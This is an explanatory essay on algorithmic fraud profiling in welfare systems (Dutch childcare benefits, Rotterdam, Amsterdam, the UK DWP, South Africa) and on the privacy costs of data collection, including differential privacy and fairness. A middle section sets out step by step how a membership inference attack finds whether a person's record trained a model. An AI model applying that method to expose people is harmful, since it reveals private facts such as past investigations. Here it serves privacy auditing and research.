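In Australia and the UK, the agencies had too little information about the people they accused, whereas the Dutch tax authority's benefits office had data on claimants' nationality and treated it as a sign of risk.

The office paid parents part of the cost of childcare. From 2013 it used a model trained on past applications to score new ones for the risk of error or fraud, and officials examined those with the highest scores. The model took into account whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The Dutch Data Protection Authority concluded in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. The office had also kept records of the second nationalities of about 1.4 million Dutch citizens years after it should have deleted them.

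The Dutch tax authority had a legitimate reason to collect some information about the citizenship of parents who applied for childcare benefits, because those without Dutch citizenship had to be living in the country lawfully to qualify. But it needed only a yes or no about lawful residence. Nationality revealed more than that, and once it was on file, officials could use it for other things. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how suspected fraud by 120 to 150 people of Ghanaian nationality led officials to look up about 6,000 Ghanaian applicants. Even if every suspect had been guilty, at least 97% of the people in that search would have had nothing to do with the fraud.

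Parents who could not document part of their costs, or had missed a small contribution, often had to repay the whole year's benefit, and debts of tens of thousands of euros were common. The officials who reviewed a flagged file did not know why the model had selected it, so they could not check a specific concern or tell parents what to respond to. A parliamentary inquiry called the result an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month. Tens of thousands of parents have since qualified for compensation.

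More accurate nationality records would not have helped these parents. Deleting the nationality field would have ended the most direct discrimination, though proxies for nationality might have kept error rates unequal between groups. The repayment rules would have been just as harsh.

### Rotterdam's 315 facts

From 2017 to 2021, the city of Rotterdam scored about 30,000 welfare recipients a year with a model that used 315 features, not including nationality, and it called in people with high scores for investigation. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED obtained the model and its training data and published their analysis in 2023.

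The features included age, sex, neighbourhood and command of Dutch. Others came from caseworkers' notes, such as the length of a person's last relationship and their ability to persuade other people. The journalists changed one feature at a time and watched the score. Being a woman, having children or speaking poor Dutch raised it. Language skill served as a proxy for migration background, which was what the city's own Court of Audit had warned about in 2021. (An audit of the Dutch student-finance agency later found that its checks, too, fell unequally on students with a migration background, although the agency had not selected by ethnicity.)

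The model was trained on 12,707 earlier investigations, and the journalists found that it did only modestly better than choosing people at random. Rotterdam had collected intimate facts about tens of thousands of people but gained very little accuracy from them. A caseworker's impression of someone's character is a poor measure of whether that person reported their income correctly, and it is likely to be worse when the two do not share a language. The city stopped using the model in 2021.

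### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam tried to avoid these problems. Its model, Smart Check, assessed new welfare applications and flagged those that deserved a closer look before the city paid anything. The best account is a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, published in June 2025. The city gave the reporters unusual access.

The designers used only 15 features, including the applicant's assets, previous benefit claims and number of past addresses. They left out sex, age and nationality, and avoided obvious proxies such as postcode. They chose a model that adds up a separate contribution from each feature, so that a caseworker could see why it had flagged an application. They trained it on about 3,400 past investigations and consulted outside experts. They also presented the plan to a council that represents welfare recipients,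 which opposed it.

The first version of Amsterdam's model still wrongly flagged applicants with a migration background more often than others. The team corrected this by reweighting the training data, so that past cases in which a person with a non-Western background had made a significant error counted for less and similar cases involving Western applicants counted for more.

The standard formula shows how this works. The weight of each case is

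w = P(group) × P(outcome) ÷ P(group and outcome),

where P is a share of the training data. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 past investigations concerned migrants and found errors in 240 of them (60%), while the other 600 also found 240 errors (40%). Errors turned up in 48% of all cases. A migrant's error then gets a weight of 0.4 × 0.48 ÷ 0.24 = 0.8, and a non-migrant's error gets 1.2. A migrant's clean file gets 1.3 and a non-migrant's gets about 0.87. In the weighted data, both groups have an error rate of 48%, so the model no longer learns that migrants make more mistakes.

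The calculation requires a group label for everyone in the training data, but not for new applicants. It also assumes that the recorded difference is a distortion, for instance because investigators were quicker to suspect migrants. Reweighting is a sensible repair if that assumption is correct, but it makes the model less accurate if the difference was partly real.

Smart Check appeared to work on the old data, and the wrong flags were spread almost evenly between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. In 2023 the city ran a pilot on about 1,600 real applications, and caseworkers also judged each one. The bias returned, but Smart Check now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others, and women more often than men. It was also no better than the caseworkers at finding the applications that needed investigation. Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible, ended the project in November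 2023.

Chance may explain part of the reversal. If the 1,600 applicants were half men and half women, and the model wrongly flagged about a fifth of each, differences of up to four percentage points could arise by chance. But welfare applicants also differ from the people the city had previously chosen to investigate, so weights that balance errors among the people investigated may not balance them among applicants. And the team had balanced the errors by background, not by sex.

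More fundamentally, reweighting adds no information about anyone, so it cannot reduce measurement noise. To reduce the total number of wrong flags, Amsterdam would have needed features that better explained people's circumstances, and Rotterdam's experience suggests that just adding many more features would not have provided them. Asking applicants about their circumstances might have helped, but caseworkers could already do that without a model.

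Amsterdam's failure is a strong reason to test a correction on live cases before relying on it, even if it worked on old ones. But this is one case with one small dataset, so it doesn't prove that a fair and useful model is impossible. The city found the new disparities because it checked for them, and it stopped before using the model to choose whom to investigate citywide.

### Britain's checks on Universal Credit

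IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported in November that the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) was testing an AI model to pick which claims for Universal Credit, the main benefit for working-age people, should go to a Targeted Case Review. The department says staff will make all the decisions. A review can still be a burden even if staff find nothing wrong, because claimants may have to hand over months of bank statements and answer questions about their household.

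A month earlier, an MP had asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation since 2023, how many of those referrals were correct, and how the rates differed by protected characteristic (traits such as race, sex and disability). The department replied that it does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", and gave no rates for any group (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). That answer would still be true if a model selected claims for review, because a review is not formally a fraud investigation, though a claimant may hardly notice the difference.

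The department's internal assessment of an earlier model, which looked for fraud in requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, was made public in December 2024 through a freedom of information request. It found significant differences in how the model treated people by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The assessment had not tested for race, sex or religion. The department regarded the system as reasonable and proportionate because a person made the final decision, though this protects people better from wrong refusals than from needless reviews.

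The Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act 2025 lets the DWP require banks to find and report the holders of accounts that receive certain benefits and match set criteria, such as savings above the £16,000 limit for Universal Credit. The banks must not share details of individual transactions, and a match alone does not prove that a claim is wrong.

This design exposes less information than a demand for full statements would, but it shares a weakness with the Australian and HMRC schemes, because a balance does not show whose money it is or whether the rules count it. A carer may hold an elderly parent's savings, and the rules ignore some lump sums, such as certain compensation payments. The department can learn this only by asking, so the number of people harmed will depend largely on whether it asks before it stops payments.

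### Bank deposits in South Africa

South Africa has gone further in automating such decisions. Its Social Relief of Distress grant, introduced in 2020, pays R370 a month (about US$23) to people with almost no income. Everyone must apply online. Software checks each application against government databases, and the social security agency looks at applicants' bank accounts every month.

Legal scholar Mark Gaffley explains in Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) that any deposit could count as income, including a loan or money received for someone else. The income limit is R624 a month, so a woman who receives R700 from neighbours to buy their groceries could lose the grant, and so could someone who receives an occasional gift from relatives. The state has looked into these people's bank accounts without finding out what the money was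 for.

Gaffley writes that the number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022, after new rules tightened the process. Not all of those who dropped out were eligible, so the fall does not measure the errors. The campaigners who went to court, the Institute for Economic Justice and #PayTheGrants, say that 33% of people were wrongly excluded through database errors and that 99% of appeals were rejected, according to allAfrica's *South Africa* (2026). These figures come from one side of the case, but if they are even roughly right, the appeals process is not correcting the databases' errors.

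In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria found several of the rules unconstitutional, including those that authorised the automated bank and database checks. It ordered the government to accept applications in person and to stop counting gifts and one-off payments as income. The agency would struggle to exclude these payments using deposit totals alone. It would have to ask people about their deposits, ignore irregular ones, or read the transactions more closely, which would expose more personal information.

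The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. The government's lawyers acknowledged that outdated databases could wrongly exclude people, but said that applicants could appeal and have the information corrected (Damons, 2026, *South Africa*). They argued that replacing the automated process with human decisions would cause "administrative paralysis", with about 15 million people on the system. The Treasury warned that the changes could cost up to R139 billion a year, but that estimate was for a larger grant and a higher income limit, not for more careful checks. The court had still not ruled on 25 November, when about 8 million people were receiving the grant (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*).

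### Should governments stop profiling claimants?

In June 2026 Amnesty International called for a ban on risk-profiling systems, arguing that they discriminate and can produce misleading results that violate international human rights law (Computer Weekly, *Amnesty calls for ban on AI risk-profiling systems*, 2026). The Dutch cases support much of this argument. Rotterdam's model was not neutral even without nationality as an input, and Amsterdam's was unfair despite careful design. When an agency promises to fix the next model with better data, claimants bear the risk that that model will fail too.

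Agencies reply that they have to check someone. The DWP told Parliament that it aims to save £14.6 billion from fraud, error and debt by 2030–31, and that benefit fraud has fallen from a peak of 3.0% to 2.2%. Neither figure isolates the effect of any model. HMRC defended its travel-data search as less of a burden than regularly asking every family to confirm its eligibility.

The figures partly support that argument. Error and fraud account for about 2% of Child Benefit spending. If about 2% of claims were wrong, HMRC would have had to question some 465,000 randomly chosen families to find the 9,300 ineligible ones it found by questioning 23,800. Without targeting, an agency must question many more honest people or leave more errors uncorrected. But a random check that takes each family five minutes may do less harm than a targeted one that stops the money for weeks, and it would not single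 out people who cross a border often.

A ban on AI profiling alone would not have stopped Robodebt or the schemes run by HMRC and the South African agency, because none of them needed a model that learns from past cases. Robodebt used simple division, and the other two compared records against fixed rules. A rule requiring agencies to ask for an explanation, and consider it, before they stop a payment or raise a debt would have covered all three.

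## What does the extra data cost the people it describes?

An agency that asks people for an explanation before stopping a payment then holds a record that may name an employer, a clinic or a relative abroad. A thief or a hostile official may later get hold of that record. Even if nobody does, a model trained on such records can reveal information about the people in them, and some people will give up a benefit to avoid being recorded. Researchers have measured some of these harms much better than others.

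### Telling who was in the training data

A membership inference attack reveals whether a model was trained on a particular person's record. In oversight, that alone can be damaging. Rotterdam trained its welfare model on past investigations, so anyone who learned that a neighbour's record was in the training data would know that the city had investigated the neighbour.

Strobel and Shokri (2022), in *Data Privacy and Trustworthy Machine Learning*, describe the risk as a game. The developer trains a model either on a dataset that includes a person's record or on the same dataset without it. The attacker sees only the finished model and has to guess which. A common attack works like this:

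1. The attacker obtains the person's record from somewhere else, including the true outcome, and gains access to the model's predictions.
2. The attacker trains several stand-in models on similar data, noting which records went into each.
3. For every record, the attacker calculates the loss, which measures how far a prediction was from the truth. Records that went into a model usually have a lower loss than records that didn't.
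4. The attacker picks the threshold that best separates the two kinds of record.
5. The attacker runs the person's record through the real model and guesses "member" if the loss is below the threshold.

One standard loss is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the true outcome. If the model gave the neighbour's true outcome a probability of 99%, the loss is 0.01, and if it gave 70%, the loss is 0.36. With a threshold of 0.1, the attacker would guess that the neighbour was in the training data in the first case but not in the second. Researchers usually test an attack on equal numbers of members and non-members, so random guessing is right half the time.

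Securing the database does not stop this attack, because the information leaks through the model's predictions. But the attacker must already have most of the person's record and learns only one more fact. An official who can demand the whole file does not need the attack. The experiments below are laboratory audits, which are better evidence of how much information a model leaks than of how often those leaks harm people.

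### Equal errors and exposure

Chang and Shokri found in *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) that making a model's errors more equal across groups can expose the group that the correction is meant to help. In an experiment that Strobel and Shokri reproduce, Chang and Shokri trained a decision tree on law-school admission data, constraining it to wrongly reject qualified applicants from two groups at similar rates. The constraint made their privacy attack, which used a separate threshold for each group, more successful against qualified members of the disadvantaged group. The risk grew as they forced the two error rates closer together. Groups that the original model had treated worst also faced the greatest risk after the correction.

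The likely cause is memorising, which means fitting individual records instead of a general pattern. A decision tree with ten yes-or-no questions in a row can sort people into 1,024 boxes. If the training data include only a few dozen members of a group, many boxes will contain at most one of them. The tree can then classify that person correctly by storing their outcome, without learning anything that applies to the next applicant. Constraining the tree to make fewer errors on the group encourages this. The model becomes unusually accurate on the people in its training data, and an attacker can detect that.

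This loss of privacy comes from equalising errors without adding information about why the group behaves differently. A feature that explained the behaviour should give the model a general pattern to learn, so it memorises less. Collecting more records of the group should also reduce memorisation, but it means recording more people.

Explanations of a model's decisions can also reveal who was in its training data. Many systems list the facts that most influenced a decision, and Strobel and Shokri report that attackers can use these lists alone to infer whether someone was included. If a small change in one fact would have reversed the prediction, the model was probably unsure, and models tend to be less sure about people they were not trained on. Withholding explanations would be a poor remedy because people need them to contest a wrong flag, but an operator can at least give each explanation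 only to the person concerned.

### Measuring the people most at risk

Most audits of membership inference apply one threshold to everybody, or one to each group, which can miss the people whose records stand out. Suppose a model predicts badly for an unusual person, with a loss of 2.0 if their record was left out of training and 1.0 if it was included. The difference is easy to spot, but an attacker using a general threshold of 0.1 would guess "non-member" in both cases.

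In *On the Fairness of Privacy Protection*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) set a threshold for each record. Doing this exactly means training hundreds of models with and without one person's record, then starting again for the next person. At 400 models a record, an audit of 600 records would take 240,000 models. Their shortcut trains each model without a random selection of records, so the same 400 models can be used for everybody.

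Exposure here is twice the attack's accuracy minus one, so guessing scores 0 and a perfect attack scores 100%. The test data were images of handwritten digits, with each digit treated as a group. The gap between the most and least exposed digits was 2.5 percentage points with a single threshold, 1.2 with one threshold per group, and 4.9 with one per record. Privacy noise, random error that developers add to hide individual records, reduced the 4.9-point gap to 3.5 points.

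The experiment used digits rather than data about people, so it doesn't estimate how exposed migrants are in a bank's model. It does show that an audit based on group averages can miss at least half of the gap. That matters most for atypical groups, whose members are more likely to have records that stand out.

### Counting exposure in a fairness test

In a paper from July 2026, Naidu (2026), in *Privacy Cost as Equity Input*, proposes that a fairness test should include exposure as a cost. A group that involuntarily bears more of it should get proportionally more benefit from the system. For each group, the measure is

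ratio = R ÷ δ,

where R is the share of the group that gets the favourable prediction and δ is the overfitting gap, the model's accuracy on the group's training records minus its accuracy on new ones. A large gap is a sign of memorising, and it sets an upper limit on the success of one simple membership attack. The system passes if the ratio is the same for every group.

Naidu tested the measure on census data about income. Favourable predictions were most equal between racial groups with some privacy noise, but the ratios were most equal with none. On data from COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, Black defendants had both more exposure and more harmful predictions. An ordinary comparison of prediction rates did not reveal this double disadvantage.

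The ratio works less well for oversight, where nearly everybody gets the favourable outcome. In the worked example, the system clears 97.7% of honest people in the majority and 90.9% in the atypical group. If the overfitting gaps are 1 point and 3 points respectively, the ratios are 97.7 and 30.3. If better data cut the atypical group's false positive rate from 9.1% to 2.3%, removing three-quarters of its wrong flags, the group's ratio would rise only to 32.6. The operator could also pass the test without helping anyone, by letting the model memorise the majority until its gap was 3 points too.

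Naidu presents the principle as one ethical position among several. The principle also treats a benefit to the group as compensation for a person's exposure, though the person whose record leaks may not benefit. Reporting exposure and false positive rates side by side would avoid these problems.

### How few facts identify someone

Identifying someone in a file without names doesn't require machine learning. Suppose 50 of the 100,000 people in the worked example come from one country. A lender shares a file that lists each person's sex, age band (one of seven) and type of work (one of ten), along with their income, their transfers and whether the system flagged them. There are 2 × 7 × 10 = 140 combinations of sex, age band and type of work, so on average about 714 people share each one. A neighbour who knows that a woman is in her forties and works in catering can't tell which of about 714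 rows is hers.

If the file also records country of birth, and the 50 people are spread evenly over the combinations of sex, age band and type of work, about 35 of them are the only person from their country with their combination. Anyone who knows those four facts about one of the 35 can find that person's row and read everything else in it. In reality, many of the 50 may work in the same trade, which makes them harder to tell apart, while the group's only accountant is easier to find.

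One standard defence is k-anonymity, which merges categories until at least k people share every combination. With k set at 5, the 50 people can fill at most ten combinations, so the lender would have to drop the type of work or merge the country into a region. But the type of work may be what explains an irregular income, and merging countries can hide the group whose misclassification the lender wanted to find. *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness* (Andrus and Villeneuve, 2022) gives the example of health and education researchers who have tried to separate Asian Americans from Pacific Islanders, because the joint category hides worse-off groups. K-anonymity also doesn't help if all five people who share a combination have the same secret.

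### Records that immigration officers wanted

In the largest recent test of whether data stays with the agency that collected it, the US government sought tax, health-insurance and food-aid records for immigration enforcement, or for purposes that courts feared would include it.

Congress restricted the sharing of tax records after the Watergate scandal in the 1970s. But in July 2025 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) began to process requests from Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) for the last known addresses of up to 1.28 million people. The law required ICE to supply each taxpayer's address first. Raymond (2026) reports in *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules* that the IRS accepted any five- or nine-digit number in the address field, even if it was not a real postcode. By the time a judge blocked the policy in November, the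 IRS had handed over 47,289 records. Three federal appeals judges unanimously upheld the block on September 8, 2026 (Bramwell, 2026, *Appeals Court Upholds Block on IRS-ICE Taxpayer Data Sharing Agreement*).

Data from Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, has had less protection. According to a complaint by the National Health Law Program (2026), sharing with ICE began in the summer of 2025. That December, a federal judge in California, Vince Chhabria, allowed health officials to pass on certain details, but found the government's policies "totally unclear" about what else they would share. In January 2026, according to court filings described in Michigan Public's *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (2026), officials improperly gave ICE data on millions of people. ICE then passed the data to Palantir, a data-analysis company whose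 app shows agents the addresses of people they may be able to deport. Palantir told NPR that the dataset had been purged.

In September the judge ordered 22 states and the government to agree on the scope of his injunction, because he was unsure how it applied to people who came to the country as children and have temporary protection from deportation (Law360's *Calif. Judge Seeks Clearer Limits On ICE Use Of Medicaid Data*). The same month, a judge in New York refused to stop the health department from sharing aid recipients' information with the Department of Homeland Security, which includes ICE. According to Law360's *NY Judge Won't Block HHS Sharing Of Aid Recipients' Info*, the nonprofits that sued had not shown that recipients faced irreparable harm.

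The US Department of Agriculture demanded that states hand over records of applicants to the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), saying the records would help it find waste and fraud. A group of states sued on July 28, 2025, and won a preliminary injunction on October 15, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *SNAP Data Demand*. The Illinois Attorney General says the court pointed to the government's statements that it meant to use the data for purposes unrelated to overseeing benefits.

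The department renewed its demand that winter and threatened to withhold money. In February 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney barred it from cutting funds to 21 states and the District of Columbia for refusing (JURIST's *US federal court blocks SNAP funding cuts*). But Raymond reported that 28 other states had already handed over their data. A recipient's protection therefore depends on where they live. The main case continues, and in October a Michigan judge paused a federal suit for that state's records until the California court rules (Law360's *Feds' Mich. SNAP Records Fight Paused Pending Calif. Ruling*).

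The courts often sided with people in the records, but some rulings came after the data had been transferred. An injunction can stop further transfers, but it can't erase what agents have already learned, such as an address. An operator that collects sensitive facts to reduce wrong flags should therefore consider what a later government could do with them, as well as what its current privacy policy permits.

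### The 1940 US census

A confidentiality law also protects people only until legislators change it. The 1940 census recorded people's race under a legal promise that the Census Bureau would not reveal their answers. After Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, the bureau gave the US Army counts of Japanese Americans down to the city block, which helped the Army remove about 120,000 people, most of them American citizens, from the West Coast and confine them in camps.

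Those counts contained no names. In 1942 the Second War Powers Act suspended the promise of confidentiality. The historian Margo Anderson and the statistician William Seltzer later found that in 1943 the bureau gave the Secret Service the names and addresses of 79 people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area. Congress restored the protection in 1947.

When a group is small and lives close together, a table of counts can be enough to find its members, so deleting names would not have protected the people in this case. The law that protects people's answers when they give them may also no longer protect them by the time someone wants to use the data.

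### People who stay away

Fear of being recorded can make people lose money or medical care even if no one misuses their data. The best evidence comes from Secure Communities, a US programme that spread county by county from 2008. When local police took an arrested person's fingerprints, the programme automatically checked them against immigration records. In *Fear and the Safety Net* (2018), the economists Marcella Alsan and Crystal Yang compared Hispanic households headed by US citizens with other households, before and after the programme reached their county.

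The citizens could not be deported, but they may have feared exposing relatives or friends. Their use of food aid and enrolment in subsidised health insurance fell significantly. The falls were larger in households that included non-citizens and in places where fear of deportation was high, and smaller in cities that limited their cooperation with immigration officers. The economist Tara Watson had earlier found, in *Inside the Refrigerator* (2014), that stricter enforcement also reduced Medicaid enrolment among non-citizens' children, including children who were citizens.

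Both studies measure the effect of enforcement as a whole, so they cannot separate fear of data sharing from fear of meeting an officer. The fingerprints also did not come from benefit offices. But the studies do show that people act on what they think might happen to someone close to them, so they may not be reassured when an agency says its own records are safe.

Some people in Britain limit what they disclose without giving up a service. For *Minoritised Ethnic People's Security and Privacy Concerns and Responses*, Quyoum, Wong and colleagues (2025) interviewed 101 people from ethnic minorities in England and Scotland about online health, housing and energy services, and analysed the 44 interviews that covered privacy or security in some depth. Some interviewees chose "prefer not to say" whenever they could. Others gave the vaguest category available, such as "Black other" instead of "Black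 Caribbean", or left out their full surname. A few stopped using online services. Some feared that refusing to answer would look evasive.

Past events gave them reason to worry. The National Health Service once had to share patients' details with the Home Office, and in the Windrush scandal the state wrongly denied services to Black British people and deported some of them. One participant, whom police had stopped more than 40 times, hesitated even over the researchers' consent form. The study doesn't show how common avoidance is, because Quyoum and colleagues selected interviews in which people had raised these concerns, and it had no comparison group from the white majority.

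Avoidance also distorts the data that an operator would use to find unequal errors. In the worked example, the system wrongly flags 451 of 4,950 honest atypical people, or 9.1%. Suppose that 30% of them, 1,485 people, record themselves as majority members, and that they are the people wrongly flagged most often, at a rate of 15%. The records of atypical people would then include only about 228 wrong flags among 3,465 people. The measured false positive rate for atypical people would fall to 6.6%, even though the system had not changed.

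### Who decides what the groups are

Andrus and Villeneuve, writing at the nonprofit Partnership on AI, argue that data about group membership carries risks beyond leaks. A form may have no category that fits a person, such as when it offers only "male" and "female" to someone who is neither. Someone else may also choose the category for them. An operator can ask people directly, have staff label them, or infer the label from facts such as a name and postcode. Asking gives people the most control and is probably the most accurate method, but many don't reply. Inference covers everyone cheaply, but without their knowledge and with more mistakes. One common American method can sort people into only six census categories.

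Even an accurate self-description can mislead an audit. A woman may describe herself as mixed-race while strangers see her as Black. If an investigator treats her with suspicion because of how she looks, an audit based on her own description will count the harm in the wrong group. Identities can also change over time, so Andrus and Villeneuve recommend that operators at least let people update their records.

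Labels can also be used for purposes they were not created for. The US government built a risk-scoring tool called PATTERN to predict reoffending and guide prisoners' rehabilitation. In March 2020, officials told the prison service to use it to decide whom to send home during the pandemic, although it was not designed for that. In another case, after users of the dating app Grindr learned that it had shared their HIV status with analytics firms, far fewer disclosed it there.

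Members of the group also lose control over what counts as fair treatment. The organisation that holds the data chooses the test, and it may choose one that its system already passes. Insurers, for instance, have long defended charging some groups more by arguing that everybody should pay for their own risk. An audit can also distract from the question of whether the system should exist, as when a bank publishes equal error rates for an unnecessary check.

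Andrus and Villeneuve suggest that groups manage their own data through cooperatives or through trusts with independent trustees. Some Indigenous nations in North America already run their own data collection and reject the blood-descent rules that outsiders used to define their members. A cooperative or trust could refuse a request that a single customer could not. But it would not remove the risk to people outside it, since data about some undocumented migrants can help officers find others who never agreed to share anything.

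### Comparing a leak with a wrong flag

A rough calculation shows when extra data is worth these risks. In the worked example, asking all 4,950 honest members of the atypical group for one more fact prevents about 215 wrong flags, while asking only the 451 already flagged clears about 289. Suppose that a leak would expose everyone who answered, and that it would harm each of them some number of times more than a wrong flag does. The collection does more good than harm only if the chance of a leak is below the following limits:

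| Harm of a leak, compared with a wrong flag | Highest acceptable chance of a leak if the operator asks the whole group | The same if it asks only after a flag |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times as bad | 0.4% | 6.4% |
| 1,000 times as bad | 0.004% | 0.06% |

The first row might describe an embarrassing disclosure, and the second a deportation. If the chance of a leak is 1% a year, it is about 10% over ten years, 0.08% over a month and 0.02% over a week. For the embarrassing fact, either way of asking is defensible if the operator deletes the answers within a month, but neither is defensible if it keeps them for ten years. For a fact that could lead to deportation, asking is defensible only after a flag, and only if the operator deletes the answers within about three weeks.

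The numbers are invented, and they leave out people who stay away and the burden of answering. The calculation also adds up harm across people. This is easier to defend for questions asked only after a flag, because the person who runs the risk may also be the one cleared. Group labels help only if the operator measures its errors and corrects them, and some of Quyoum and colleagues' interviewees doubted that organisations would. Others were willing to give their ethnicity for the greater good, and one pointed out that such records had revealed higher death rates from COVID-19 among some minorities in England.

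Refusing to collect data does not necessarily protect people's privacy. If HMRC had first checked the wage records it already held, it would have spared thousands of families its intrusive Child Benefit enquiries.

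## Can differential privacy remove the conflict?

A leaked statistic or trained model can expose people because each person's record contributes to it. Differential privacy limits that contribution by mathematically guaranteeing that a result would be almost equally likely with or without any one person's data. Developers usually achieve this by adding random noise. NIST, the US standards agency, notes that the US Census Bureau and large technology companies already use differential privacy. If it had no side effects, an operator could learn from atypical people's records without exposing any of them.

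### What ε means

Let x and y be two datasets that differ in one person's record, and let M be a procedure that uses some chance to turn a dataset into a result, such as a count or a trained model. M is differentially private if

Pr(M(x) is in S) ≤ e^ε × Pr(M(y) is in S)

for every such pair of datasets and every set S of possible results. The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the guarantee. At ε = 0.1, one person's record can make a result at most 1.1 times as likely. At ε = 1 the limit is 2.7 times, and at ε = 5 it is 148 times.

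Suppose an attacker thinks a neighbour's record is equally likely to be in the data or not. After seeing the result, the attacker can be at most 52% sure that the record is there if ε is 0.1, 73% if ε is 1, and 99.3% if ε is 5. A smaller ε therefore gives stronger protection, and ε = 5 guarantees little in the worst case.

An operator can add a random number to a count before publishing it. The number comes from the Laplace distribution, a sharply peaked curve centred on zero, with a scale of 1 ÷ ε. At ε = 1 the typical error is 1.4, so a bank that had wrongly flagged 451 atypical customers might publish 450 or 453. The published figure would reveal very little about whether any one customer was among them.

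Privacy loss adds up over repeated releases. As Watson (2026) explains in *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI*, two results from the same data, each with ε = 1, have a combined ε of 2. By that rule, twelve monthly counts with ε = 1 each have a combined ε of 12. An operator that frequently checks its error rates must often add more noise to each check or accept weaker protection.

The definition above is called pure differential privacy. Most private model training uses an approximate version, which adds a small number δ to the right-hand side of the formula. Roughly, δ is the chance that the guarantee fails, and developers usually set it below 1 divided by the number of people in the data.

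### The same formula as fairness

Dwork and colleagues pointed out that differential privacy is a special case of their fairness condition, D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y). For privacy, x and y are datasets instead of people, and M gives each a result instead of a decision. D is the logarithm of the largest ratio between the probabilities of the same result for x and y, and d(x, y) is ε times the number of records that differ. For datasets that differ in one record, the condition limits the ratio to e^ε, as differential privacy requires.

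Individual fairness and differential privacy share a form but protect against different things. Individual fairness compares two people whom a system scores, while differential privacy compares two datasets from which the system might have learned. A bank could train a model with very strong differential privacy that still flags every customer who sends money abroad. It could also treat similar customers alike and then publish all their records.

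An operator also can't apply the privacy guarantee to the decision about a person. A flag would then have to reveal little about the customer's own record, so changing that record could change the chance of a flag by a factor of at most e^ε. With ε = 1 and a 2.3% chance for an honest customer, a fraudster's chance could be no higher than 6.2%, and the system would miss nearly all fraud. Differential privacy can therefore protect the records a system learns from and the statistics its operator publishes, but not the facts a flagged customer has to give the bank to get an account released.

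### An impossibility result

Even for training data, privacy can conflict with equal error rates across groups. In *On the compatibility of privacy and fairness*, Cummings, Kimpara and colleagues (2019) found cases in which differential privacy rules out exactly equal false positive and false negative rates, even if the developer knows everything about the population. Other researchers cite the paper for a broader claim, that no procedure can combine pure differential privacy with equal error rates and still do better than giving everybody the same answer.

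The published proof of that claim has a gap, according to Agarwal, in *Trade-Offs between Fairness and Privacy in Machine Learning*. Cummings and colleagues had constructed a population in which a rule was supposed to treat two groups unequally, but both groups had the same rate there. Agarwal then proved a stronger version, which covers approximately equal error rates as well as exact ones. In terms of fraud checks, the argument has three steps:

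1. Suppose a training procedure has any chance, however small, of producing a certain rule from one dataset. Under pure differential privacy it must also have some chance of producing that rule from a neighbouring dataset, because a positive number can't be smaller than e^ε times zero. A chain of small changes connects any dataset to any other, so the procedure could produce the rule from every dataset.
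2. If the procedure is certain to produce only fair rules, the rule must be fair for every possible population.
3. Suppose the rule flags an atypical customer with one record and clears a majority customer with another. Imagine a population in which every atypical customer has the first record and nearly all of them are honest, while every majority customer has the second and nearly all are fraudsters. The rule flags all the honest atypical customers and none of the honest majority ones, so it is unfair there.

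Only two rules survive: flag everybody or flag nobody.

Agarwal's argument holds for any finite ε, even an ε of one million, which provides no practical privacy. The conflict comes from requiring the procedure to be fair with certainty on every possible population, including ones no bank will ever encounter. Agarwal suggests studying realistic populations, or procedures that only have to be fair with high probability. Mangold, Perrot and colleagues (2022), in *Differential Privacy has Bounded Impact on Fairness in Classification*, regard such impossibility results as mostly about unrealistic cases.

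Weaker requirements for privacy and fairness can be met together. Cummings and colleagues proved that a private procedure can achieve approximately equal error rates with high probability, and they gave an efficient one. Jagielski, Kearns and colleagues designed two more in *Differentially Private Fair Learning* (2018), using approximate differential privacy. The first step of Agarwal's argument fails under this definition, because its δ term means a procedure may produce a rule from one dataset with a tiny probability and never produce it from the neighbouring one.

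The remaining cost is accuracy. Sanyal, Hu and Yang (2022), in *How unfair is private learning?*, related this cost to the number and size of small subgroups in the data. They found that accepting lower overall accuracy can allow good fairness under strict privacy.

### Why private training hurts small groups

Neural networks learn through many small corrections. For each record, the computer calculates a gradient, which is the change to the model's internal numbers that would most improve its prediction for that record. The standard method of private training alters this process:

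1. Draw a random batch of records and calculate the gradient for each.
2. Shrink any gradient longer than a set limit down to that limit, so that no single person can move the model far. This is called clipping.
3. Add the clipped gradients together, add random noise in proportion to the limit, and update the model with the result.

Bagdasaryan et al. (2019) showed in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* that the accuracy lost to differential privacy falls mainly on small groups. They trained a model to recognise handwritten digits and cut the number of eights in the training data from 5,851 to 500, leaving about 6,000 of each other digit.

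| Training method | Accuracy on the rare digit (8) | Accuracy on a common digit (2) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither clipping nor noise | 97% | 99% |
| Both, with ε = 6.23 | 77% | 98% |

Clipping alone or noise alone reduced accuracy on the eights only to 93%, and most of the loss came from combining them. The model made large errors on the eights, so their gradients were long and clipping shortened them the most. After 60 rounds of training, the average gradient length was about 110 for the eights and 11 for the common digits, while the clipping limit was 1. A batch of 256 records contained two or three eights, compared with nearly 30 of each common digit. The noise therefore drowned out the clipped gradients from the eights, while those from the common digits added up. With only 50 eights, the private model could not learn the digit at all.

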